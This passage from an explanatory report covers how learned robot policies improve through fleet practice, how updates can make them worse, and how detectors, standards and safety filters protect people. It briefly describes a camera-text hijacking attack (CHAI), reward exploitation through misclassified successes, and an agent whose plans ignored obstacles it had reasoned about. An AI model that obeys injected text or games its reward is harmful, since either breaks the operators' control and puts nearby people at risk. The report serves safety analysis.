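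Later work has applied practice to general models. Amin and colleagues had to work out which of several thousand movements caused a failure. Physical Intelligence gives the example of a robot that can't fit the coffee holder into an espresso machine because it gripped the holder at a bad angle much earlier. To find such mistakes, a second model, called a value function, estimates from the current images how many steps remain before success. If the estimate rises after a movement, that movement was probably a mistake. The robot then trains on both good and bad movements, each with a text label marking it as better or worse than usual, and at work it is given the "better" label.

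Four robots practiced folding T-shirts and shorts for two rounds without any corrections. They split 300 attempts per round, and the number of items folded per hour rose by 50%. Box assembly was harder, and each round took 600 unaided attempts and 360 with interventions, or 160 robot-hours if every attempt lasted the full ten minutes allowed.

Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) describes a method that needs far fewer resources. It keeps the large model fixed and trains a small network to adjust the movements that model generates during the most delicate stage of a task. Training a robot to plug in a network cable took two hours but used only 15 minutes of robot data. Resets and other overhead took up the rest of the time, so the robot's learning speed was no longer the main constraint.

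The other 2026 studies spread practice across fleets of robots. In *SOP*, going from one robot to four cut the time to reach 80% success in shelf restocking from 174 minutes to 72. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained one policy for eight tasks at once, from restocking a freezer to brewing tea, on a mixture of successes, failures and human corrections. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) used no human corrections. When an attempt fails, its method takes up to three seconds of recording from just before the end and searches the whole fleet's successful attempts for moments that look similar. It then trains on those moments more often. In a test with 16 robots packing phones, switching off this search lowered the success rate from 86.7% to 64.2%.

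| Study | Practice | Result | Human help that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 1 to 2.5 hours for most tasks, 6 for the longest | Average success 100%, against 49.7% for imitation | Constant watching, with fewer corrections over time |
| Amin and colleagues, boxes | Two rounds of 960 attempts | Output per hour doubled | Labels, resets, corrections |
| Physical Intelligence, network cable | 15 minutes of robot data | Median attempt cut from 228 time steps to 66 (146 for a human operator) | Resets, with corrections optional |
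| *SOP* | 10 robots for 3 hours | Success of 94 to 98%, with output per hour roughly doubled | Corrections, resets |
| Wang and colleagues | 16 robots for 4 hours, about 60 robot-hours | Average score up from 0.76 to 0.95 | Scoring, corrections when needed |
| *Learning from Fleet Experience*, phone packing | 96 robots, 660 robot-hours, 9,834 attempts | Success up from 79.2% to 98.3% | Labels, resets, safety watch |

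The 96-robot study comes closest to learning without a human teacher, but its robots had already been trained with human corrections. Across five tasks, correction training raised average success from 36.3% to 81.0%, and practice without corrections then added another 16 points. People could stop demonstrating once the policy succeeded often enough to generate its own good examples, but they still judged every attempt and reset the task afterward. In a working warehouse, the arrival of the next parcel may reset the task, but a person or an automated system still has to judge whether the previous attempt succeeded.

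These robots were also mostly arms at fixed stations, doing jobs the researchers had chosen. This report has no comparable fleet result for robots that drive through a crop or past strangers, where a failed attempt can have worse consequences than a reset.

### How an update can make robots worse

New training can overwrite old skills. *SOP* guards against this by giving every task equal weight and drawing at least a fifth of each task's examples from the old demonstrations. During online training, Wang and colleagues adjust only the part of the policy that produces movements and leave the part that interprets images and language unchanged. Amin and colleagues restart each round from the original pretrained model because they found this helped prevent drift over successive rounds. Even so, *SOP* leaves open whether a fleet can keep acquiring new skills without forgetting old ones.

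An update that helps in one place can also do harm elsewhere. *Learning from Fleet Experience* tested every policy on two robots that had contributed no training data. On the harder tasks, training on corrections from a single robot could make the policy worse, perhaps because it had learned the quirks of one workstation and one operator. Practice without corrections on eight robots also lowered success in stool assembly and phone packing. Those robots were all the same model and did the same job at a table. Two warehouses with different shelving, floors and lighting would presumably differ far more than those robots' workstations did.

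Average scores can hide such losses. When Wang and colleagues tried HG-DAgger on their eight tasks, the average rose from 0.76 to 0.85, but the score for making tea fell from 0.64 to 0.60, so a robot used only to make tea would have got worse.

Learning on the job also depends on how well people teach the robot. Amin and colleagues mark every human correction as good, which is reasonable only if the experts correct well, and they concede that even experts are inconsistent. The six people who drove the robots in *Learning from Fleet Experience* completed only about 81% of their attempts on average. Luo and colleagues warn against repeatedly steering the robot all the way to success, because the system then overrates the situations it was in, and training can become unstable. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) criticizes existing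 methods for treating all the steps of a rescued attempt alike, which means a mistake that forced the person to step in can share the credit for the eventual success.

A policy may also learn exactly what its score rewards and still behave badly. The score in Amin and colleagues is simple:

- −1 for every step before the end
- 0 at the end of a successful attempt
- a large penalty at the end of a failed one

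This teaches the robot to finish the job quickly, but it does not account for how close the gripper passes to somebody's hand. Wang and colleagues list as a limitation that their method does not explicitly address safety. Automatic judges add another risk, because they can reward the robot for failed attempts. The success classifiers that Luo and colleagues trained were usually more than 95% accurate, but a robot that practises for hours may come across camera views that are wrongly classified as success, and will then be rewarded for producing more of them. The team collected extra examples where necessary to correct such errors.

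The last danger is that a bad policy can spread to every robot in a fleet. Wang and colleagues send the latest policy to all 16 robots every 50 training steps, and restarting a robot after a bad update would load the same policy again. Ordinary faults, such as a crashed computer or a lost connection, are much easier to contain. In the 96-robot run, 30 breakdowns affected 22 robots, but the fleet lost only 1.3% of its working time because the software restarted each robot separately while the others kept working. Commercial services may widen the reach of a single release. Since October 2026, Physical Intelligence has let customers in a test programme run its models from the cloud on their own robots.

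### Gated release

In a gated release, a new policy must pass fixed tests before any working robot receives it. Wybe Labs' draft scheme gives a robot a higher ceiling for gated releases than for unchecked fleet learning. DAgger already includes a simple gate. Its guarantee applies to at least one policy in the series, not necessarily the last, so the algorithm returns the one that did best in validation.

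The failed updates are the best evidence that release gates can work. The comparison on two outside robots showed which policies had got worse after practice on eight robots, and a rule of "release only if better than the current version" would have stopped them. Updating less often need not hold learning back. With 16 robots packing phones, *Learning from Fleet Experience* reached 86.7% success when it sent out a new version every 500 training steps, compared with 75.0% for every 100 steps and 80.0% for every 1,500.

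But a gate can only catch problems large enough to show up in its tests. The final phone-packing policy succeeded in 118 of 120 trials, which is consistent with a true success rate of about 94% to 99.5%. A test of that size would reveal a drop to 80%, but could easily miss a doubling of the failure rate from 2% to 4%. It would provide almost no information about an injury that happens once in 10,000 attempts. A big fleet can run more trials quickly. The 96 robots completed 24 attempts a minute, so they could run another 120 in five minutes if people were there to reset and judge each one.

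The choice of score also matters. After the first round of box assembly in Amin and colleagues, the success rate rose but output per hour fell. Output doubled only after the second round. A gate based on output would have correctly kept the intermediate version from customers, but stopping training at that point would have prevented the later gain. Developers can avoid this conflict by letting unfinished versions practise on separate robots.

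### Shadow testing and rollback

In shadow testing, the current policy controls the robot while the new one receives the same camera images and computes what it would have done. Engineers study the cases where the two policies' actions differ. The new policy puts nobody at risk because the robot doesn't carry out its actions, and the test includes the clutter and lighting of the real site.

DAgger's theory shows why shadow testing alone can't be enough. The old policy still controls the robot during the test, so the new policy's errors are measured only in situations the old policy leads to. A new policy with a low error rate there can still go badly wrong once it controls the robot and its small errors accumulate. Shadow testing is useful for rejecting a policy that chooses absurd actions. Before approving one, developers also need to let it act, first on test robots and then on a few closely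 watched working robots, so that a fault they missed doesn't reach the whole fleet at once.

Rollback means returning the robots to an earlier version of their policy when the new one performs poorly. It requires a stored copy of the old policy, a record of which version each robot runs, and a measure that reveals the problem soon enough. The fast distribution in *SOP* could in principle deliver an old version as quickly as a new one. A robot should still switch at a safe moment, since changing policies while it holds a heavy load could cause an accident.

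There is little direct evidence for shadow testing or rollback on learned robots, so the case for them rests mostly on reasoning and their long use in other software. The training procedures in *SOP* and Wang and colleagues send out the newest policy without testing it first, which is defensible in a supervised experiment but a poor model for an unattended site. Rollback is also more complicated for robots, because restoring the old policy doesn't remove the faulty policy's recordings from the shared training data. Unless engineers can identify and remove those recordings, the next round of training may teach the same fault again.

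## How do learned robots fail, and can they tell when they need help?

A frozen policy repeats its mistakes whenever the same situation comes up, although a bad update cannot make it worse. Some mistakes are obvious at once, such as a carton on the floor. Others are harder to notice because the robot keeps working smoothly while doing the wrong thing. How long a robot can run unwatched depends on how often it fails and how many of its failures it detects early enough for somebody to respond.

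### How a frozen policy fails

Many failures come from distribution shift, when a robot's inputs differ from its training data. For example, a supplier may switch from cardboard to glossy film, or low October sun may shine straight into a field robot's camera. The policy still produces a movement because it is defined as a probability distribution over possible movements, p(a₁, …, aₖ | o, l), given an observation *o* and an instruction *l*. The probabilities must add up to one whatever *o* shows, so the policy always outputs some movement unless engineers add a way to signal that it has no suitable one. Robots that run the same frozen policy also share its weaknesses, so film that causes one arm to fail will probably cause every arm in the building to fail the same morning.

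Some unfamiliar inputs are deliberate. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes an attack called CHAI, in which someone tries to hijack a robot by placing deceptive text in view of its camera.

Errors that compound over a task are hard to detect because each step looks acceptable given the one before it. For example, a robot arm folding a shirt might make the first crease a centimetre off, start the next fold from that crooked edge, and end up with a crumpled bundle.

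A robot that makes a mistake confidently does not raise an alarm. For example, it might pick the wrong one of two nearly identical bottles, set it down neatly and record a success. The motion and gripper force would match those of a correct pick, so only checking the label would reveal the error. Written reasoning is also an unreliable check. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports on an AI agent that reasoned explicitly about the obstacles around it and then produced plans that ignored them.

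A robot can also lose its connection to a policy that runs remotely. UA.News reports that Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers, which adds delay. A robot moving at 1.5 metres a second travels 15 centimetres during each tenth of a second of delay. If the link drops, the robot needs an onboard fallback. Stopping is good enough for a cart in an empty aisle but not for a humanoid in mid-step. Running the policy on the robot avoids this problem, but the robot still can't call a remote supervisor during an outage.

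### What a 99% success rate means over a shift

Long tasks turn small error rates into large ones. If each step succeeds with probability p, and one failed step ruins the task, a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. For 100 steps at 99.9% each,

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905,

so about one task in ten fails. At 99% per step, only 37% of tasks would succeed. To complete 99% of its 100-step tasks, a robot can afford about one failed step in 10,000.

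The formula assumes that steps fail independently and that the robot never recovers. If the robot corrects half of its errors before they matter, its effective success rate rises to 99.95% per step and it completes 95% of its tasks. The humanoid in the Mercedes-Benz trial, which moved metal brackets from bins into trays, showed some recovery. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026), Google DeepMind says that the robot corrected gaps by itself as they appeared.

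Short tasks cause trouble through repetition. An arm that makes 1,000 picks an hour with 99% success leaves 10 exceptions an hour, or one every six minutes. If each exception needs a person, the arm has barely passed the five-minute mark for Level 1 on the Illinois scale. The higher levels require far better success rates at that speed:

| Illinois level | Time between interventions | Failures allowed | Success rate needed |
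|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 1 in 83 picks | 98.8% |
| 2 | 1 hour | 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% |
| 3 | 8 hours | 1 in 8,000 | 99.988% |
| 4 | 3 days | 1 in 72,000 | 99.9986% |

Wybe Labs' draft scheme would be stricter still. For one illustrative grant, at level A3 in a certified institution, Eide and Holt allow at most 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, or one every 400 hours. An arm making 1,000 picks an hour could need help with no more than one pick in 400,000.

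Average exception rates also don't show when exceptions are bunched together. Eighty exceptions in an eight-hour shift could be spread evenly, or they could all come in the last hour, after a pallet of unfamiliar bags arrives. Distribution shift makes the second pattern quite likely, and a supervisor who can handle ten exceptions an hour may not be able to handle eighty.

### Finishing the task unsafely

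Success rates count a task as done no matter how the robot did it. *When the World Is the Test Suite* gives the example of a program that puts a coffee pot on the burner but hits another object on the way. SafeVLA-Bench, a 2026 test by Fan and colleagues, checks for such events by comparing the full record of each simulated run against safety rules. Policies that succeeded at more than 90% of tabletop tasks were unsafe in 18 to 28% of episodes. Since fewer than 10% of episodes failed, at least 8% must have been both successful and unsafe. In RoboCasa, a set of simulated household tasks, 38 to 56% of the successful runs broke at least one rule. A violation does not imply an injury, and some may be as mild as nudging a jar, but a buyer who sees only the success rate can't tell whether the robot committed mild violations, serious ones or none.

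The same split appears in models that plan a robot's actions. In *BeSafe-Bench* (2026), GPT-5 had the highest success rate, but it completed the task unsafely in 40.99% of its runs. RoboBrain2.0, a model built for robots, had a better safety rate. Manipulation policies also broke safety rules in many of their failed runs, which suggests that they may continue a dangerous action after the task has gone wrong. A robot that could detect failure and stop would avoid some of that harm.

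### The ASIMOV-2.0 tests of physical judgement

A robot may also misjudge what is dangerous. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tests this with ASIMOV-2.0, a Google DeepMind benchmark for general models that interpret images and plan, rather than for the policies that drive a robot's joints. The team drew on injury reports from about 100 US hospitals and on safety standards for industrial robots. One AI model turned this material into scenarios, another could criticize the drafts, and human raters supplied the correct answers. The team dropped cases where the raters disagreed too much.

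| Part | Material | What the model must do | Result for 2025 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | 319 written scenarios | Name the likely injury and its severity, and judge what a proposed action would do | Three leading models averaged 92.3% on the type of injury, but top models scored only 74% on the effect of an action |
| Video | 287 generated clips, 5 to 10 seconds long | Recognize the risk and find the last moment at which a robot could prevent the injury | Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average |
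| Constraints | 164 images, each with a stated limit of the robot's body | Point only to objects or places that respect the limit | Models broke the limit in 38.6 to 75% of cases |

The models did best on written descriptions, which robots rarely get. Accuracy at recognizing risks fell by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5 when they had to work from video. Their timing was also too imprecise for a moving machine. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within half a second of the right moment in 56% of clips. A cart moving at 1.5 metres a second travels more than a metre in 0.75 seconds.

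The constraints part comes closest to a robot's daily work. One prompt sets a limit of 10 kg per arm, requires both arms for anything between 10 and 20 kg, and rules out heavier objects. The model must point to the items in a picture that the robot may lift. In another case, the gripper is a simple clamp that can't hold objects whose weight would make them rotate, and all three leading models chose an unsafe grasp. Models erred most often on limits of this type, which concern the shape and kind of gripper.

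Every tested model broke the limits in at least about 30% of cases, according to the paper's introduction. The scoring is strict, because a single point on a forbidden object counts as a violation even if the model's other points are right. That seems fair for a robot, because dropping one heavy box can injure someone even if the robot lifted the others correctly.

Much of this weakness came from a lack of training. Jindal and colleagues trained a robotics model on just 200 further examples, using reasoning that listed each object and marked whether it met the limit. The model then had a lower violation rate than any of the major models, and its reasoning was half as long. Its general pointing accuracy barely changed. More time to reason also helped small models, which had generally scored below large ones. A small model on board lets an unattended robot keep working without a network, but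 it may judge danger less well, and extra reasoning takes time.

### What the 2026 models can do

Those 2025 scores are already out of date. In July 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2, a planning model that hands movements over to a separate VLA. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, a commentary on a software vendor's blog, collects the results from DeepMind's own charts:

| Safety test | Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 (April 2026) | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini Robotics ER 2 |
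|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following safety instructions | 47.2% | 95.9% | 91.4% | 97.9% |
| Detecting people within a metre | 51.1% | 77.1% | 83.4% | 93.0% |

The jump within four months is large. The instruction test resembles the constraints part of ASIMOV-2.0, but the two may differ in content and scoring, so the 97.9% score doesn't show that violations fell from 38.6% to 2.1%. Oddly, a robotics model from April did worse than general models on both tests, so a buyer can't assume that a model is good at physical safety just because its maker built it for robots.

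Finding people remains harder than following instructions. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that the model stops a humanoid when somebody comes near and resumes work once the area is clear. A 93% score means seven errors in a hundred, which could be missed people or needless stops. According to Utomo, in the developer documentation, the live-streaming version accepts one camera frame per second, and a brisk walker covers about a metre and a half between frames. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes stopping for people as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The company's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), prohibits safety-critical uses, including any work where a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury.

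*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark released with the model. The benchmark tests whether the planning model refuses unsafe actions, and whether it can predict that a task is impossible and request human intervention when uncertain. The launch post gives no scores. Utomo notes that DeepMind put them in a separate technical report.

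Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed in November 2026 with a method that reviews the robot's reasoning during a task to avoid hazards. Infobae reports that in DeepMind's tests, safe task completion rose by 33% with obstacles nearby and by 43% with people nearby. These are relative improvements, so a 43% rise could take a robot from 35% of tasks completed safely to 50%, or from 65% to 93%.

None of these scores covers a whole shift. Eide and Holt point out that ASIMOV leaves out sensor errors, imprecise motors and disturbances that accumulate over hours of work. A score on one task can also be a poor guide to performance on a similar one. Using the same hand, the earlier Gemini Robotics 2 succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. Screwing a bulb in requires keeping it aligned while turning it, and a site manager comparing job descriptions might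 not expect that to matter so much.

General language models can also control robots, but their performance depends heavily on what they control. Anthropic found that they mostly fail when they drive the joints directly, but can complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervise a pretrained controller or use simple orientation tools. Newer models are much better at adjusting their strategies, though none could control a humanoid without a pretrained policy. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes an evaluation in which a model directly steered a real robot's gripper, and the researchers stopped after unsafe actions damaged the hardware.

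A good plan can still fail if the policy carrying it out is poor. In DeepMind's tests, ER 2 succeeded 60% of the time when it directed a real robot running a VLA and 74% when it directed a person who controlled the robot remotely. Utomo thinks the person fills in what the instructions leave out and recovers from bad grasps. An unattended robot has to do both by itself or detect that it needs help.

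### How a robot can detect its own failure

One warning sign is **spread among predictions**. Engineers run several separately trained copies of a policy on the same image, or draw several movements from one policy, and measure how far apart the answers are. For m predicted movements a₁ to aₘ with average ā, the usual measure is the variance:

s² = [(a₁ − ā)² + … + (aₘ − ā)²] / (m − 1).

Suppose five predictions place a grasp 10, 11, 10, 9 and 10 centimetres from the edge of a box. The variance is 0.5, and the robot goes ahead. If the predictions are 2, 18, 10, 4 and 16, the variance is 50, and the robot should probably stop.

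However, disagreement isn't always a sign of trouble. A cart can pass a pillar on the left or the right, so its predictions may differ widely even though each is safe. Averaging them would steer the cart into the pillar. Agreement can also mislead, since copies trained on the same recordings may all make the same confident mistake, with variance close to zero.

A detector for **unfamiliar inputs** compares what the robot perceives, rather than how it moves, with its training data. It turns each camera image into a list of numbers that summarizes the scene, then measures how far that list is from those of the nearest training examples. This tests directly for distribution shift and can raise an alarm before the robot moves. However, the detector may raise a false alarm over a harmless change, such as a new logo on a carton, and may miss a failure in which everything looks familiar, such as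 a carton slipping from the gripper.

Engineers can also train a detector on **the policy's internal signals**, the numbers the network computes as it turns an image into a movement. They label recordings of successful and failed attempts, then train a small classifier to produce a failure score at every moment. The detector can pick up patterns that aren't visible in the chosen movement alone. But it needs examples of failure, which good policies rarely produce, and it may miss types of failure that weren't in its training set.

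*Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Visual Language Action-enabled Robots* adapts eight uncertainty measures and five quality measures to VLAs, on the grounds that success rates don't measure the robot's confidence or how well it carried out the task. Both matter for supervision. For example, if two policies each succeed 95% of the time, but only one's uncertainty rises before most of its failures, a site can leave that one alone for longer.

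A separate model can watch the robot's video instead, which works even if the policy gives no sign of doubt. Hansen and Xu say that ER 2 can catch spills, slips and misalignments while a task is under way. The figures from DeepMind show how far this has come:

| What the model judges from video | ER 2's result |
|---|---|
| Whether the task succeeded or failed | 82.4% (Claude Opus 5 scored 81.0%) |
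| Which fifth of the task the robot has reached | 57.4% accuracy (guessing would give 20%) |
| When a key event happens | 91.3% accuracy, with an average error of 0.96 seconds |

These numbers do not separate missed failures from false alarms, and a supervisor needs to know both. A timing error of nearly a second matters little when a robot is checking that it has closed a rubbish bag, but it is too long when a glass is slipping. A remote supervisor also needs time to understand the alarm and react, so a useful warning has to come several seconds before the damage. A warning that early usually relies on signs of trouble rather than the failure itself, which makes false alarms more likely.

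Models that judge a robot's actions tend to approve plausible mistakes. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) criticizes systems that reduce such judgements to a single score or a yes-or-no decision, because that hides what the robot is unsure about. Its robot chooses between acting, asking a question and requesting an intervention. If somebody asks for "the cup" and there are two, the robot can ask which one they mean, but if it knows which cup and can't grip it, a person has to step in and perhaps record new training data. At a site with remote assistance, this choice determines whether somebody can help with a ten-second answer or has to take control of the robot.

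### Setting the alarm threshold

Each of these detectors produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which it raises an alarm. Conformal prediction sets that threshold from past cases so that the miss rate stays under a chosen limit.

Suppose a warehouse operator is willing to miss 10% of failures. Engineers take 19 failed attempts that the detector was not trained on. For each one, they record the highest score the detector gave while there was still time to respond. The four lowest scores are 0.22, 0.31, 0.38 and 0.45. The engineers set the alarm to sound at the second-lowest score, 0.31, or above. If the next failure arises in the same way as the others, its score is equally likely to hold any rank among the 20 scores. The detector misses the failure only if its score is one of the two lowest, which has a 2/20, or 10%, chance of happening.

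In general, with n past failures and a miss limit α, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where

k = α × (n + 1), rounded down.

If k is zero, there are too few failures to support the guarantee. A limit of 1% requires at least 99 past failures. A policy that fails once in 1,000 attempts would need about 99,000 attempts to produce that many, and someone would have to identify which attempts failed.

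The method works with any detector, however crude, because it relies only on the ranking of the scores, but a poor detector will raise many false alarms. Engineers can instead apply the same procedure to successful attempts, which are plentiful, to limit false alarms, but then it doesn't guarantee a limit on misses. The 10% limit is also an average over all failures, so a detector could catch every dropped box, miss every crushed one, and still meet the limit if crushed boxes were rare enough.

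The guarantee no longer holds when conditions change, because the new failures don't resemble the old ones. If the 19 cases came from cardboard boxes in summer light, the scores for glossy bags in winter might mostly fall below 0.31. The true miss rate could then be 40% instead of the guaranteed 10%. Updating the policy can cause the same problem, since the new version may fail differently and produce different scores. Engineers can collect new failures and recalculate the threshold, but until they do, the robot is least protected just when distribution shift is causing more failures. A separate check for unfamiliar inputs can signal that the old threshold may no longer apply.

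### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Take a robot that fails once in 1,000 attempts, and a detector that catches 95% of failures and raises a false alarm on 2% of successes. In 100,000 attempts:

- 100 fail, and the detector catches 95 of them
- 99,900 succeed, and the detector raises an alarm on 1,998 of them

Of the 2,093 alarms, 95 are real, or about 1 in 22. At 1,000 attempts an hour, a supervisor would get about 21 alarms an hour, and typically one would be real. A supervisor who has answered twenty false alarms in a row may well dismiss the next one too quickly.

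In a laboratory where the policy fails one time in ten, 84% of the same detector's alarms are real, a much higher share. As the policy improves, real failures become rarer while false alarms stay about as common. Buyers can therefore learn little from published detection rates unless they also know the failure rate at their own site. At one failure in 1,000, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to just under 0.1% for half of the alarms to be real.

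If ER 2's 82.4% score on video applied equally to successes and failures, it would raise about 176 false alarms in 1,000 attempts with only one real failure. More frequent checks require a lower false alarm rate per check. If the checks err independently, a detector that runs once a second through a 100-second task must keep its false alarm rate to about 0.02% per check to stay at 2% per attempt.

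Adding a second detector can reduce false alarms. Suppose a robot raises an alarm only when two independent detectors both flag a failure, each with a 95% catch rate and a 2% false alarm rate. In 100,000 attempts with 100 real failures, both detectors would flag about 90 of the real failures and raise 40 false alarms, so 69% of alarms would be real. However, the number of missed failures would double from 5 to about 10. Real detectors often share a camera, so glare that causes an error in one may also cause an error in the other, and the gain will be smaller. A camera-based detector is therefore better paired with a weight sensor under the tray than with another model that uses the same video.

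A robot that can safely pause doesn't have to send every alarm to a person. It can take two seconds to look again and retry the grasp, then alert the supervisor only if the attempt still looks wrong. Twenty-one such pauses an hour add up to 42 seconds. This works for a parcel resting on a tray, but not for a load already slipping over a walkway, where the robot may have less than two seconds left.

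## What protects people when the learned software is wrong?

In the usual design, the learned policy chooses the robot's movements, and a separate layer of sensors, simple logic and brakes is meant to prevent injuries. This layer can slow or stop the machine whatever the policy has chosen. Engineers keep it simple so that they can list the ways in which a scanner, a relay and a brake might fail, which nobody can do for a learned policy.

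The safety layer covers only dangers that somebody anticipated. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) quotes the standard definition of a safety function as achieving or maintaining a safe state "in respect of a specific hazardous event". A scanner that stops an arm when a person approaches won't stop it from pouring solvent into the wrong tank. The design protects against collisions much better than against most other harms a bad policy can cause.

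### Fences, scanners and stops

The oldest protection is a fence with a gate that cuts the power, and it is weakest when someone has to go in to do something the machine can't do for itself. Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* describes three early deaths of people who had gone in for that reason. In 1979 Robert Williams climbed a storage rack at a Ford plant to fetch parts by hand because the automated inventory system had a fault, and a one-ton transfer vehicle crushed him. In 1981 Kenji Urada jumped a safety fence in Japan to repair an arm and accidentally switched it on. In 1984 an American operator crossed a safety rail to clear away scrap.

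Where a fence would get in the way, a **laser scanner** can watch the floor around the robot. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a common arrangement with two fields. The robot slows in the outer warning field and stops when somebody enters the inner protective field. If *d* is the distance to the nearest person, and d₀ and d₁ are the edges of the inner and outer fields, the robot's speed between them is

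speed = normal speed × (d − d₀) / (d₁ − d₀).

When the field's edges are 1.3 and 3.3 metres from the robot, the robot slows to half speed if a person is 2.3 metres away. It speeds up again by itself once the field is clear.

**Speed limits** work without detecting anyone. A separate circuit measures the robot's speed and stops it if the policy commands too high a speed. ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, defines "reduced speed" as at most 250 millimetres per second. Some arms may also touch people if the contact is gentle. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standard's 2025 edition gives force and pressure limits for 29 regions of the body, and treats clamping a hand against a table differently from knocking a hand that can move away.

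A **contact bumper** is a soft edge with a pressure switch inside. It reacts only after the robot has touched somebody, so the robot has to stop within the depth of the padding. A cart that reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 2.5 m/s² can stop within 10 centimetres of padding only if it is moving at 0.5 metres a second or slower.

A **geofence** is a boundary on a map that the robot must not cross. It does not detect people, and if the robot's estimate of its own position is off by two metres, the robot can go up to two metres past the boundary.

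An **emergency stop** is a button that a person presses, and standards treat it only as a supplement to other protection. At an unattended site there may be nobody to press it, so safety then depends on protective stops, which sensors trigger automatically. Some protective stops still need a person afterwards. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a test cell built at Siemens in which the robot stays still after a stop until an operator acknowledges it. At an unattended site, someone would have to intervene after every needless stop of that kind.

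### Performance levels

The standard ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions by how often they may fail dangerously, which means failing in a way that leaves people unprotected. Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)* lists the five levels:

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | At worst, one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 hours (about 1 year) |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 hours (11 years) |
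| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 333,000 hours (38 years) |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million hours (114 years) |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 million hours (1,140 years) |

The figures are average failure rates, so dangerous failures add up quickly across a large fleet. A thousand robots running day and night at the worst rate level d allows would together have a dangerous failure about every six weeks. Such a failure injures someone only if a person gets in the way before anybody finds the fault.

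The level applies to the whole chain, from the sensor through the logic to the part that stops the motor. Engineers calculate it from the failure rates of the components, the amount of duplication, and the share of faults that the system detects in itself. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2011 edition of ISO 10218 generally required level d, while the 2025 edition sets a minimum level for each safety function.

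### How far away must the robot start to stop?

A scanner's protective field has to be large enough for the robot to stop before a person reaches it. The formula comes from a 2016 specification, ISO/TS 15066, which is now part of ISO 10218-2:2025. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, give it as

S = Sₕ + Sᵣ + Sₛ + C + Z_d + Zᵣ.

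- Sₕ is how far the person travels until the robot has stopped
- Sᵣ is how far the robot travels while it reacts
- Sₛ is the robot's stopping distance
- C allows for a hand or arm that reaches in before the sensor registers it
- Z_d and Zᵣ allow for errors in measuring where the person and the robot are

Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres a second, the standard assumption when nothing measures the person's speed. The robot moves towards the person at 1 metre a second, reacts in 0.1 seconds, then brakes evenly to a stop in another 0.4 seconds. The person covers 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 metres. The robot covers 0.1 metres while reacting and 0.2 metres while braking. With 0.2 metres for the last three terms, the total is 1.3 metres.

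Most of that distance is the person's own walking, so any delay adds a lot to it. If a slow camera system raised the reaction time to one second, the robot would need more than 3.6 metres. Higher speed also increases the distance, partly because a faster robot takes longer to brake. At 2 metres a second with the same brakes, the distance doubles to about 2.6 metres.

The clearance a robot needs also depends on how fast the engineers assume people will move. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes 0.8 metres a second in a small workspace, so its slow arm needs roughly 35 centimetres. At the standard walking speed, the same arm would need about 53 centimetres. Neither assumption covers people running, and a night patrol robot may well meet some who do. A person running at 4 metres a second towards the robot in the first example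 would need 2.5 metres of clearance. If the field were only 1.3 metres deep, they would reach the robot while it was still moving.

### Monitors and filters

Using a scanner to stop the robot whenever someone comes close is safe but slows the robot's work. Two other designs interfere less with the learned policy. In **runtime assurance**, the policy controls the robot by default while a monitor checks, many times a second, whether a simpler trusted controller could still bring the robot to safety from its current state. If that is about to become impossible, the trusted controller takes over. On a cart, for example, the trusted controller might only brake in a straight line, so the monitor would check that the braking path is clear and trigger the handover while the cart still has room to stop.

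A **control barrier function** corrects the policy's commands instead of replacing the policy. Engineers define a function h of the robot's state x that is zero or positive whenever the robot is safe. The filter then allows a command u only if

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −γ × h(x),

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and γ is a positive number that the engineers choose. Far from danger, h is large and may fall quickly. Near the boundary it may fall only slowly, and at the boundary not at all, so a robot that starts safe stays safe. Among the allowed commands, the filter picks the one closest to what the policy asked for.

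For a robot that approaches a person standing still, h could be the distance between them minus 1.3 metres. If γ is 1 per second, the robot may approach at up to 2 metres a second from 3.3 metres away, but only 0.5 metres a second from 1.8 metres. The speed limit falls linearly with distance, as it does in the scanner's warning field. If the person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres a second, the robot has to back away at 0.6 metres a second when they are 2.3 metres apart, because h is then 1 metre and may shrink by only 1 metre a second. The guarantee holds only if the robot can back away in time.

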